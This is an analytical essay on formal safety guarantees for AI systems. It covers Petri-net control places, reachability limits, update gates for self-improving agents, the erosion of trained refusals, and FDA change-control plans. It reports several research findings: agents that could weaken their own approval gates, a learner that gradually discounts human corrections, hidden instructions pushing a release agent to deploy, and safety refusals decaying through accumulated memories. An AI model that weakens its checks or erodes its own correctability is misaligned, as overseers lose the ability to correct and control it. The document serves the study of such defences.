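Basir uses Petri nets to describe gradual change precisely. C. A. Petri introduced this type of diagram in his 1962 doctoral dissertation, and *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (Esparza and Nielsen, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which are events. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. A marking lists how many tokens each place holds.

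A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place its outgoing arrows point to. A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings leads to it from the initial marking.

Suppose a welfare office has three review posts, all filled. The place "filled posts" holds three tokens, and the place "vacant posts" holds none. The event "cut" moves a token from filled to vacant, and "restore" moves one back. The marking (filled, vacant) starts at (3, 0), and three cuts take it through (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (0, 3), where no reviewer is left.

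Basir calls the markings that must never occur forbidden. His definition of responsible execution is

Reach(N, M₀) ∩ M_bad = ∅.

N is the net, M₀ is its initial marking, and Reach(N, M₀) is the set of markings the net can reach from M₀. M_bad is the set of forbidden markings. The formula requires these two sets to share no markings. If (0, 3) is forbidden, the office fails the test, even if no manager intends to make a third cut.

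By Theorem 1, a system is responsible if and only if it always stays within the acceptable markings. This nearly restates the definition of responsibility, since a forbidden marking is reachable exactly when some finite series of permitted steps leads to it. The definition is more debatable than the theorem.

This definition ignores probability, so an agency whose three reviewers could all resign on the same day counts as irresponsible, even if it treats them so well that this is unlikely. Like any safety property, it also ignores usefulness, so an agency that never processes a claim would satisfy it. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) avoids the second problem for Petri nets by also requiring that the system can always still finish its task, although finishing may include handing the task to a human.

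### Keeping one reviewer in post

Engineers can repair the small net by adding a control place that starts with two tokens. Each cut removes one token from this place, and each restoration returns one.

| Situation | Filled posts | Vacant posts | Control tokens | Is another cut possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| After one cut | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| After two cuts | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |

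A cut lowers both the number of filled posts and the number of control tokens by one, and a restoration raises both by one. The difference between them therefore never changes:

filled posts = control tokens + 1.

A place can't hold fewer than zero tokens, so at least one post is always filled, whatever the sequence of cuts and restorations.

Control places are well established in manufacturing. *A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System* (2024) uses one to stop an event from firing twice in a row, so that no more than one token enters a place. Gu and Zhu explain that a single control place can enforce any linear limit on how often events occur, such as "no more deployments than approvals", and that the proof does not require listing the system's states.

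One reviewer may still be far too few. If arrows can move several tokens at once, a control place can tie staffing to workload. Suppose each reviewer can oversee 200 open cases. A place called "free capacity" starts with 600 tokens. Opening a case takes one token, and closing it returns one. Cutting a post takes 200 tokens, and restoring it returns them. The number of open cases can then never exceed 200 per reviewer. With 350 cases open, 250 tokens remain, so the agency can cut one post. It can't cut another until at least 150 cases have closed.

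Petri nets work well here because no single cut is objectionable on its own, only in combination with the accumulated load. But the agency can't control how many people apply, so under the workload rule new claims must wait once capacity runs out, and a long wait for benefits is itself a harm. An idle office could also use its free capacity to cut every post, so it still needs the original control place too.

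### Cuts made by a budget office

The control place works only if the system can block a cut. Suppose that a budget office elsewhere in the government decides how many reviewers the agency may employ. Engineers can still draw a control place that rules out a third cut, but the budget office will make the cut anyway, and the diagram will be wrong.

Control engineers call such events uncontrollable. A computer can find out what they make possible by working backwards from the forbidden marking. With one filled post, a single cut leads to zero, so that marking is unsafe too. With two, a cut leads to one, which is already unsafe, and the same reasoning rules out three. No safe starting point remains, so no rule for the software can guarantee that the system avoids the forbidden marking, just as no rule could protect the water tank that was too small for its valve.

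Gu and Zhu found the same problem in a simulated agent that releases software. An incident may freeze all releases at any time, and the forbidden marking is a release that goes live during a freeze. In the original design, the infrastructure completed a release automatically once the agent had started it. If an incident occurred partway through, the supervisor, the software that blocks forbidden events, could stop neither the incident nor the release, so the only safe choice was never to start a release.

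They fixed the design by splitting the release into two phases. The infrastructure still prepares the release automatically, but the supervisor can now block its publication. Of the 32 reachable markings in the new design, 30 are safe, and the agent can deploy software again.

The welfare office could use the same idea. Its software can't keep reviewers employed, but it can block decisions when no reviewer is in post. In the net, the event "issue decision" takes a token from "filled posts" and immediately returns it, so it cannot occur when that place is empty. The forbidden condition changes from "no reviewers" to "a decision issued while there are no reviewers". This guarantee is weaker, and claimants might wait months for a decision, but the system can enforce it.

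Even then, the software must register each cut before it issues the next decision. If the personnel department reports departures once a month, the net may still count a reviewer who left weeks ago.

### Can an objective or later oversight give a guarantee?

According to Basir's Theorem 2, if a forbidden state is reachable, no objective and no after-the-fact governance can guarantee that a long-running system will avoid it. Basir argues that an objective changes which paths the system prefers but does not remove any of them. Exploration gives each path some chance of being taken, and later oversight reacts only after the harm has occurred.

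Whether this is right depends on what counts as part of the system. If the learned policy could choose any event the net permits, the conclusion follows, since one possible policy is to make three cuts in a row. But a trained policy also limits what can happen. Suppose the software makes the cuts and has learned to do so only when at least two posts are filled. If it never acts at random and nobody retrains it, the office will never reach zero filled posts, even without a control place.

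In this case, the policy and the control place rule out exactly the same event. The supervisors Gu and Zhu compute are also rules that assign a set of permitted actions to each marking, so the mathematical distinction between a policy and a structural constraint is not sharp.

The practical difference is still large. Anyone can check the control place with one line of arithmetic, and retraining the model doesn't change it. A large neural network usually has neither property. Basir's argument is therefore strongest for adaptive systems, where people expect the policy to change, and weakest for a small policy that is verified and frozen.

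He also makes a stronger claim, that sustained operation "will eventually discover a path" to any reachable forbidden state. This is true if each step has the same independent chance p of leading there. The probability of reaching it within n steps is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches 1.

But the chance may fall as the system learns. Suppose it is 1/(k + 1)² at step k, which gives 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. Every step carries some risk, yet the probability of never reaching the forbidden state is

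(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

If the chances fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of having avoided the state after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. For independent steps, eventually reaching the state is certain only if the chances add up to infinity (or one of them is 1). A small remaining chance rules out an absolute guarantee, as Theorem 2 requires, but does not make disaster inevitable.

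How fast the chances fall depends on how much the system keeps exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a result close to Basir's claim for an idealised agent that always ends up performing as well as possible in its environment. With probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a situation where its rewards stay near the maximum forever, because it could then stop exploring. Real systems don't have to explore this much, but one that has to keep up with a changing world can't stop exploring entirely.

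*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that assumes the worst about unfamiliar situations and performs at least as well as a human mentor. It avoids causing kinds of events that have never happened before, and its designers don't have to define "bad". In theory, they can set the probability of this avoidance as close to 1 as they like. This does not contradict Theorem 2, because the probability never reaches 1, but few regulators would object to a gap of one in a trillion. However, nobody has a practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent.

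Theorem 2 also treats oversight as always coming too late, but losing all three reviewers takes three cuts, which leaves time to intervene before the last one. If an auditor must approve each cut before it takes effect and never approves the last one, the office can't reach zero reviewers, because the approval is part of the structure. This guarantee depends on the system having to wait for approval, so it fails if cuts can go ahead while the auditor is on holiday. Waymo's cars kept driving during school hours while regulators investigated, so that oversight could not have guaranteed an end to the violations.

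### When the system gains new abilities

Basir argues that autonomous operation expands what a system can reach, and writes this as

X_{t+1} ⊇ X_t,

where X_t is the set of states reachable within t steps. However, this formula holds for every system, even a thermostat, because allowing one more step never removes a state from the set. It does not show that learning creates new possibilities.

In a fixed net, learning only changes which of the existing events the system chooses, so the guarantee still holds after retraining. But if the welfare software gains access to the personnel system and can reassign reviewers itself, the net must include a new transition, "reassign", which a proof about the old net does not cover. If "reassign" takes a token from "filled posts" without consuming a control token, one reassignment after two cuts empties the office.

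### How hard it is to check a net

A control place needs no search, but a net with many interacting events often does. Esparza and Nielsen recount that mathematicians struggled for years to determine whether a computer can always decide if a marking is reachable. Mayr proved in 1981 that it can. They also report Hack's result that deciding whether a particular place can ever become empty is equivalent to the general problem, so a method for solving either one would solve the other. Whether this office can run out of reviewers is a question of that form, so it is not an easy special case.

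Checking whether a Petri net can reach a given state can take an enormous amount of computation. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) and *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021) established that the worst case grows like the Ackermann function. (Vector addition systems are mathematically equivalent to Petri nets.) As *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012) explains, this function eventually overtakes every primitive recursive function, a very large class. In one common version, the first Ackermann number is 1, the second is 4, and the third is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high.

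Basir's list of safeguards also includes inhibitor arcs, which let an event occur only when a place is empty. An agency might use one to forbid retraining while any appeal is waiting. With two or more such arcs, no algorithm can decide reachability for every net. *On Petri Nets with Hierarchical Special Arcs* (2017) explains that an inhibitor arc tests whether a count is zero, and that two of them are enough to imitate a two-counter machine, which can carry out any computation. Reachability stays decidable with one inhibitor arc, or with several if the places they test form a suitable hierarchy.

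These results are less of a problem for the proposal than they seem, because they concern counts that can grow without limit, and an office has a limited number of desks. If each of the six places in Basir's welfare net can hold between 0 and 10 tokens, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, possible markings, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Limits also remove the difficulty with inhibitor arcs. If at most 50 appeals can wait, "no appeals waiting" means the same as "50 free spaces", which ordinary arcs can test.

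As with the models behind shields, though, the number of markings rises quickly with detail. If each place can hold up to 100 tokens, there are about a trillion markings. Designers must therefore choose between a coarse net they can check fully and a detailed one they may not be able to check.

Some kinds of net take much less computation to analyse. Esparza and Nielsen list several, including bounded nets in which events never compete for the same token. The three-reviewer net is one of these, but it would not be if a reviewer had to choose between hearing an appeal and auditing a file.

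Forbidding bad markings one at a time causes a different problem. Alla (2009) points out in *Optimal Supervisory Control Synthesis* that a system may have very many forbidden states and so need very many control places. He gives a method for reducing the number of places, but only for certain nets.

### Counting reliance and legitimacy

Reviewers are easy to count, but Basir also wants places for the agency's reliance on scores, changes in the public's behaviour, and data shaped by earlier scores. In his account, an extra token of reliance can represent a new template, a routing rule or a management dashboard.

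Nothing establishes how many tokens each of these is worth. This matters because one of his forbidden conditions is reliance exceeding review capacity. Suppose an office has three units of review capacity and has adopted four new templates. If each template counts as one token, the office is in a forbidden state. If two templates count as one token, it is within the limit. Legitimacy is even harder to quantify. An agency could count the appeals it hears within 30 days, but it might score well on that measure by quickly rejecting them all.

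The December 2025 paper offers some formulas, but they do not remove the problem. It uses the same symbol to define the preservation of human autonomy both as the share of user actions that are neither forced nor irreversible and as the share of decisions that had meaningful human review. Its sample scorecard requires at least 0.80. If 50 of 1,000 user actions were forced or irreversible, the first formula gives 0.95. If 300 of 1,000 decisions had no meaningful review, the second gives 0.70. The same system could therefore pass under the first formula and fail under the second. The agency would also have to decide whether ten seconds spent on a file is meaningful review.

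There is a similar gap between the net and the world. Basir uses a function φ that assigns one real-world state to each marking. But many real situations share a marking, since two rested reviewers and two exhausted ones both count as two tokens. A proof about φ covers only one of those situations. Gu and Zhu state what a proof about a net needs before it applies to a real system:

- The initial marking is correct. If it includes an approval that nobody gave, the agent can use it.
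- The net keeps in step with events. If the software records the deletion of a live database as the deletion of a test copy, the net is wrong from then on.
- Every real situation that matches a permitted marking is acceptable.
- No action or outside event bypasses the software.

For staffing numbers, an agency could probably meet these conditions. For trust or legitimacy, the third one is close to the whole problem.

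Basir's own diagrams also need work before anyone could run them. He describes the harmful cycle in the welfare office as a chain of places and transitions, with one arrow from reliance to the event "oversight reduced" and another from that event to review capacity. The chain makes sense as a sketch of influences, but under the ordinary firing rule, reducing oversight would use up a token of reliance and add one of review capacity, the reverse of what he means.

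### Who decides what is forbidden

Mathematics can't determine which conditions to forbid, so Basir gives this task to governance. In the December 2025 paper, a governance board approves the limits, a stakeholder council reports harm and contributes the judgement of affected communities, a compliance officer connects the limits to the law, and a redress officer handles appeals.

Basir argues that the rules can adapt to a changing society because governance can change the net itself. An authorised body can add places, remove events or redefine what is forbidden, provided that it does so openly and remains accountable. The system can keep learning within the permitted region but can't move the boundary.

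This answers the objection but makes the guarantee conditional. The control place protects the last reviewer only until somebody adds a third token to it. A board under financial pressure might relax one limit each year, with a good reason every time. The gradual decline that the net was meant to prevent would then happen through changes to the rules. Basir requires changes to be legitimate but gives no formal test of legitimacy.

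The formula for updating limits in the December 2025 paper only adds new or revised limits to the existing set. If the board raises a permitted gap from 5% to 10%, both limits remain, and the stricter 5% limit still applies. Under the formula as written, the board could never relax a limit, which is hardly what Basir means by revising constraints.

Even so, an editable net has an advantage over the welfare office in his example, where review disappears without anyone deciding to abolish it. With a control place, somebody has to approve the change that permits the last cut, and claimants or courts can ask that person why.

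### Other formalisms and working software

Basir accepts Petri nets or any other method that can represent parallel processes, track accumulation, analyse reachability and exclude forbidden conditions absolutely. He believes that most alternatives to Petri nets meet at most two of these requirements without substantial additions.

Basir criticises the models common in reinforcement learning for reducing a system's history to its current state, but a Petri net's marking does the same. An office with one reviewer has the same marking whether it made two cuts or made five and reversed three. Basir concedes that other models can store the same counts. His better argument is that a Petri net makes those counts easier to see and audit. A shield can also exclude forbidden states absolutely if its environment model includes the relevant counts.

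Nobody appears to have built the full stack. In December 2025, Basir left reference implementations to future work. The two detailed examples in the January 2026 paper, welfare scoring and traffic control, name places and events but give no initial marking, reachability calculation or repaired net.

In a separate project, Gu and Zhu tested a similar mechanism with their release agent. They simulated 10,000 runs at each of several attack rates, up to a 50% chance per step that a hidden instruction would make the agent try to deploy immediately. The Petri net blocked every deployment that lacked an approval. A filter that looks only for malicious instructions let through unapproved deployments in about 15% of runs even without an attack, because the agent sometimes mistakenly tried to deploy too early.

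The agent was a script, not a language model, and it always went on to the next correct step after a refusal. A real agent might give up or keep repeating the forbidden request. Gu and Zhu show that blocking as little as possible can then be inefficient. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of choosing a route on which each request has a 95% chance of being forbidden. A supervisor that blocks only the forbidden action will refuse an average of 9.5 requests per run, compared with 1 if it also blocks the route.

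## Approving a system's changes to itself: limits of update gates

A system that rewrites its own prompts, tools or weights may gain abilities that an earlier Petri net does not include, so each change needs to pass a test, called an update gate, before it takes effect. Cursor's release test for new versions of Composer is one example. A Seldonian safety test would be another if it were repeated for every new model.

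Update gates become harder to rely on as changes become more frequent, because every approved version has to satisfy the constraint. A company that releases one model a year can examine it for months. At five hours a cycle, Cursor could produce about 1,750 candidate versions a year, and an agent that saves notes after every task may change even more often.

### How errors add up

Suppose a gate wrongly passes 1% of harmful changes. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 500 harmful proposals is

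1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A gate that gets stricter over time can keep the total down. If the chance of an error on the nth harmful proposal is 0.01/n², the chance of ever making one is at most

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 1.6%,

however long the series continues. By the hundredth proposal, the gate may pass a harmful change only one time in a million.

With a statistical test, the amount of data needed grows slowly with this strictness. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of cases needed for a given margin grows with ln(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of error. The hundredth test therefore needs three times as many cases as the first, and the ten-thousandth needs five times as many. Each test also needs new cases, because repeated tests on the same data let some changes pass by chance.

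*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares five gates for language-model agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflow. The agents went through 30 rounds of changes on each of three benchmarks, with two models and five repetitions. The simplest gate accepted any change that scored higher on a validation set. On average, 45.6% of the changes it accepted did not improve results on separate test questions.

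Two much stricter gates came from *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The 2025 method replaces the proof with a statistical test and divides a fixed error budget among all the tests, which limits the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, one of these gates accepted no changes and the other accepted three out of 900, probably mainly because there was too little data. If a developer divides a 5% error budget equally among 30 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of about 25 percentage points on 200 examples, and few single changes achieve that.

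Gao and colleagues' own gate limits the share of bad changes among those it accepts. Only 2.8% of its accepted changes brought no improvement, and the agents gained 24.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 23.6 with the simplest gate. The gate's test becomes more lenient as it accepts more changes, and after nine acceptances it can be ten times as lenient while using the same amount of the error budget.

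This makes sense for performance, because later gains can make up for a loss. It would be a poor way to enforce a ban on leaking private data, because a good record would make the next harmful change easier to approve. The guarantee is also loose, since the settings in the experiments allow up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose ten percentage points or more.

### When safe and harmful changes look alike

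Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit its total error over an endless series of changes and still let the system develop. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is harmful, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. The two conditions are

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

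If the total error is finite, there is some chance that the gate never accepts a harmful change. If the sum of TPRₙ is infinite, the gate keeps accepting safe changes, which rules out a gate that rejects everything. This sum counts safe changes whether or not they improve the system.

The main theorem concerns classifiers, which measure some features of a change and label it safe or harmful. It assumes that the two kinds overlap, so that harmful changes can produce any measurements that safe ones can. If A is the set of measurements that the gate accepts, then

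TPR = ∫_A (p⁺/p⁻) dP⁻,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probability densities of the measurements for safe and harmful changes, and P⁻ is the distribution for harmful ones. Hölder's inequality then gives

TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β.

C and β depend on the overlap, and β lies between 0 and 1. A gate that accepts very few harmful changes must therefore also accept few safe ones.

For example, suppose test scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1 for safe changes and 0 for harmful ones. The inequality then holds with C ≈ 2.7 and β = 2/3. If δₙ is 0.01/n², the chance of accepting the nth safe change is at most 0.126/n^(4/3), and these upper bounds add up to about 0.45. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept less than half a change on average, no matter how many were proposed.

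Scrivens proves that the sum of the true positive rates TPRₙ is finite whenever the error falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1 and the distributions are not too far apart. On a slower schedule, such as 1/(n(ln n)²), the total error is still finite, but the best possible classifier may go on accepting safe changes forever. Scrivens acknowledges that the impossibility therefore does not hold for every classifier and every schedule.

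A limit for finite series covers the slower schedules too. For normally distributed scores, the expected number of safe changes that a classifier accepts is at most

N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

N is the number of proposals, B is the total error allowed, Δ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses Δ = 1 and B = 1 and assumes that every proposal is safe.

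| Proposals | Error allowed on each | Most safe changes a classifier can accept | Accepted by a verifier that passes half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87 | 500,000 |

Scrivens lists several cases where these limits do not apply or hardly matter. Safe and harmful changes may be perfectly distinguishable, the system may choose from a finite list of changes, or all the available changes may be safe. A classifier may also be good enough for a short series of changes, such as 100 with a generous error budget.

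### Why a proof can escape

A verifier accepts a change only after proving that the result is safe. Scrivens describes a simple one for a controller that steers a robot past obstacles. Suppose the current version keeps at least a distance m from every obstacle on a fixed list of routes. Suppose also that moving the controller's parameters by a distance x shifts the robot's path by at most Lx. Any version within

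r = m / L

of the current one will then avoid every obstacle on those routes, so the gate only has to measure how far the parameters have moved. In one experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gave a radius of 0.0073. The check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

This gate makes no errors on the listed routes and accepts a constant share of small changes, so it meets both conditions. But it is also a yes-or-no rule, and Scrivens says the theorem limits any such rule. The limit does not apply to the verifier because the overlap assumption is false within the radius, where there are no harmful changes. A classifier given the distance from the approved version as input could learn the same rule. The gate needs information that separates some safe changes from all harmful ones, and a proof is one way to get it.

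The verifier also keeps every version within a radius r of the original, however many changes it accepts. To go further, developers have to run the full safety check on a new version and calculate a new radius around it. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, did this ten times for a simulated robot arm. The controller moved about 17 times the first radius, and its average reward rose by 4.3 points.

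Other methods certify regions with less restrictive shapes. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest connected region of parameters in which every model meets a given specification. If an update lands outside it, the software moves the parameters back in. The certificate holds whatever data or training method produced the update, which suits adaptive systems. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, but its proof covers only the original task, so the system could still behave unsafely in the new task it is learning.

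### Eighteen classifiers and three robots

In the companion experiments, Scrivens used a neural controller with 240 parameters to steer a simulated robot around three obstacles. About 19% of random changes to the controller left it safe. Scrivens tried eighteen classifier configurations, from logistic regression to a deep network that fitted its training data perfectly, and none met the two conditions. One gate meant to improve through retraining soon rejected everything, while most of the others kept accepting harmful changes at a steady rate.

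Scrivens also built three gates modelled on safe reinforcement-learning methods: constrained policy optimisation, Lyapunov functions and shields. All three accepted harmful changes when they evaluated each change using short trial runs. With access to the full simulation, two accepted no harmful changes, but they then needed about as much computation as the safety check they were meant to replace.

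The last tests used three simulated robots: an arm, a swimmer and a runner. Five types of classifier failed on all three, while every change Scrivens sampled within the verifier's radius was safe. For these robots, "safe" meant the reward stayed above a threshold, so the experiments measured performance more than harm.

Safe and harmful changes were also hard to distinguish, because their averages on the three robots were less than 0.1 standard deviations apart. All five classifiers for the runner accepted harmful changes more often than safe ones. In a test with artificial data, Scrivens increased the separation to 2 standard deviations, and the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of harmful ones. That error rate is still far too high for a long series of changes, although Scrivens kept the classifiers at their usual thresholds instead of making them stricter over time.

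The comparison also favours the verifier because its main test used changes about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes and none was harmful, so a gate that accepted everything would have achieved the same result. When changes are as large as those in the classifier tests, the verifier accepts fewer than one in a million.

### How well the assumptions fit

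The theorem assumes that the gate's information about each change stays limited, but developers can often run more tests. In the example with average scores of 0 and 1, a gate with an error rate of one in a million accepts only 0.009% of safe changes if it uses one score for each. If it uses the average of 25 independent scores, the separation rises from 1 to 5 standard deviations and the gate accepts about 60%. Running more tests on each new version may therefore allow a developer to meet both conditions, but it does not help if the harm never appears in the test environment.

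The verifier's zero error applies only to a list of scenarios, which in the main experiment were 100 pairs of start and finish points. A change could still cause a collision on a route not on the list. Scrivens replies that a classifier's accuracy also depends on the cases in its training data. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers classifiers, but it does not broaden the verifier's guarantee.

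Finding L is also difficult for large models. Scrivens calculates provable values for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For a language model the size of Qwen-7B, the provable bound allowed only about two training steps before the next full check, so the experiments with language models used estimates instead. Estimates can be wrong. On the robot arm with added obstacles, one of five runs accepted six harmful changes in 400 checks.

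Scrivens then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps, using ten adversarial prompts as the full safety check. The verifier accepted 79% of the steps without a full check, and the model passed all 42 full checks. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and was rated unsafe at the end. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the method works with any safety check, but the first run may have looked safe only because ten prompts were too few to find the problem.

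In physical systems, even the full check may be wrong. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that an automated test can pass a faulty grasp if its sensors do not detect the fault. Training may then reinforce that grasp, and the robot will repeat it. Restoring the old software does not repair an object that the robot has broken.

### Limiting what the system can become

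Most update gates judge a new version by its results on a finite sample. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such results still predict performance on new cases if the system can change how it learns.

In one example, a learner uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two groups. It may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its measure of success. A polynomial of degree d can reproduce any division of d + 1 points into two groups, so without a limit on the degree, the learner will eventually be able to fit pure noise. Each change looks like an improvement, but a perfect score on the old points is no longer evidence that the learner will sort new ones correctly.

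The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that worst-case learning guarantees still hold under self-modification if and only if all the models the system could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because many simple families can combine into a very flexible one.

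They propose a gate with two requirements:

1. The error on validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is a margin chosen in advance.
2. The new models must belong to a family with limited capacity, which the developers fixed before seeing the validation data.

With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the system starts with an error of 30%, the best possible model has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

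This gate would fail Scrivens's standard because it eventually stops accepting changes, although it stops when there is little left to gain. Requiring a gate to accept changes forever makes more sense when the world keeps changing, but the proof by Wang and colleagues does not cover that case because it assumes that all data come from the same fixed distribution.

The validation requirement can be very demanding. Ignoring constant factors, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where K is the limit on capacity and n is the number of validation examples. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 10 percentage points, so a change would have to reduce the error by more than 20 points. Large neural networks have far greater capacity, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they often do much better than worst-case theory predicts. For these systems, the result is more useful as a reason to limit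 in advance which tools, memory and models an agent may add.

The gate itself needs protection, because an agent that benefits from having its changes accepted may also benefit from weakening the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring changes to it to pass a second gate. They do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the last gate.

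Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, add that a system may pass its behavioural tests while becoming harder to correct. They imagine a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but whose changes to itself gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections. It keeps getting better at its tasks, while the same amount of correction has less and less effect. They therefore propose testing how strongly a system responds to a batch of corrections. So far, the evidence that competence can hide this loss of responsiveness in self-modifying agents comes from a small synthetic study.

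### How trained safety wears away

Shao and colleagues found that their coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% as it accumulated strategies, and they found similar losses from other kinds of change. In one experiment, software searched for the workflow that performed best on coding tasks. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them through a selection step. This step favoured detailed answers, including more detailed malicious code, although the workflow looked harmless. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

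When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the new data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was sudden in a simulated customer-service agent. It behaved steadily until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. To prevent this, a gate would have had to test the effect of a single saved memory.

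Agents also used tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases across eight models, either because they had written a vulnerable tool or because they had left out a necessary check. When agents examined public code with hidden malicious parts, the best model refused to turn it into a tool only 7.3% of the time. Instructing it to check the code for safety raised this rate to 69%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

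The repairs Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

A gate that checks only task performance could have accepted many of these changes. Adding a safety test would help, but its effect depends on whether it compares each update with the previous version or with a fixed minimum. Suppose a gate allows the refusal rate to fall by up to one percentage point with each update. After 45 updates, the rate could fall from 99.4% to 54.4% without the gate rejecting any of them. A fixed minimum of 95% would stop this decline after four updates.

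### Fixed invariants

Scrivens concludes that safety gates for self-improving systems "should be built on verification, not classification". Verification requires a formally defined property, such as distance from an obstacle or perhaps a limit on the error gap between groups in a fixed data set. Most responsibility constraints are much less precise. In one of Scrivens's tests, the language model GPT-2 counted as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. A model could meet this condition and still give dangerous advice.

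Developers will still need tests and trained judges to assess values such as candour. But they can prove narrower properties of the software around the model and require every version to keep them.

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, applies this approach to Antahkarana, an open-source agent system. Developers write the acceptance tests for each new capability before they build it, and a small set of invariants stays the same in every release. The most important invariant is that no action takes effect without a single-use token, which a control component issues only after approving that action. Another is that the system may make its own policy stricter, but a person must approve any loosening. When proposing policy changes, the system can write only policy rules, so it cannot edit the tests used to evaluate its proposals.

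Soni's software checked the token rule in all 291 reachable states of a simplified model. To test the checker, Soni also ran it on deliberately broken models, and it found a violation in each. The invariants did not change over the next six releases, which added memory, tools and teams of agents, while the number of tests grew from 122 to 563. In a trial with a small language model, self-improvement raised accuracy from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

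This is useful evidence that a fixed core can stay intact as a system grows substantially, although Soni designed and ran all the tests. The proof also does not cover the learned component that estimates an action's risk. If that component rates a data leak as harmless, the leak may receive a valid token without violating any invariant.

The rule about stricter policies also has a drawback. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying people from 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval. If this produces too many alerts, only a person can raise the threshold again. A system that makes many such changes unattended may become too cautious to be useful.

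## Approving future changes in advance: US medical-device law and the EU AI Act

In the United States, a regulator can approve an update gate for an AI medical device before the device goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally authorise any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But a manufacturer can now submit the device with a list of future changes and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises this plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without seeking authorisation again. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning, although most of the related duties will not apply until December 2027 or later.

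### What a change control plan contains

The FDA calls this document a predetermined change control plan. Its legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The agency explained what a plan should contain in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's August 2025 edition of this guidance is now in force. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is. A plan has three parts:

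1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and specifies how the changed device should perform.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

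A plan can cover updates that engineers make by hand and updates that the software makes automatically. The FDA expects manufacturers to test new versions on data not used in training, generally from different hospitals.

| What the manufacturer does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Makes a planned change and follows the protocol | It records the change internally and needs no new authorisation |
| Makes a planned change, but the new version misses a performance target | It will probably need a new authorisation before release |
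| Makes a significant change that is not in the plan | It will probably need a new authorisation before release |
| Decides not to make a planned change | Nothing; this does not break the plan |

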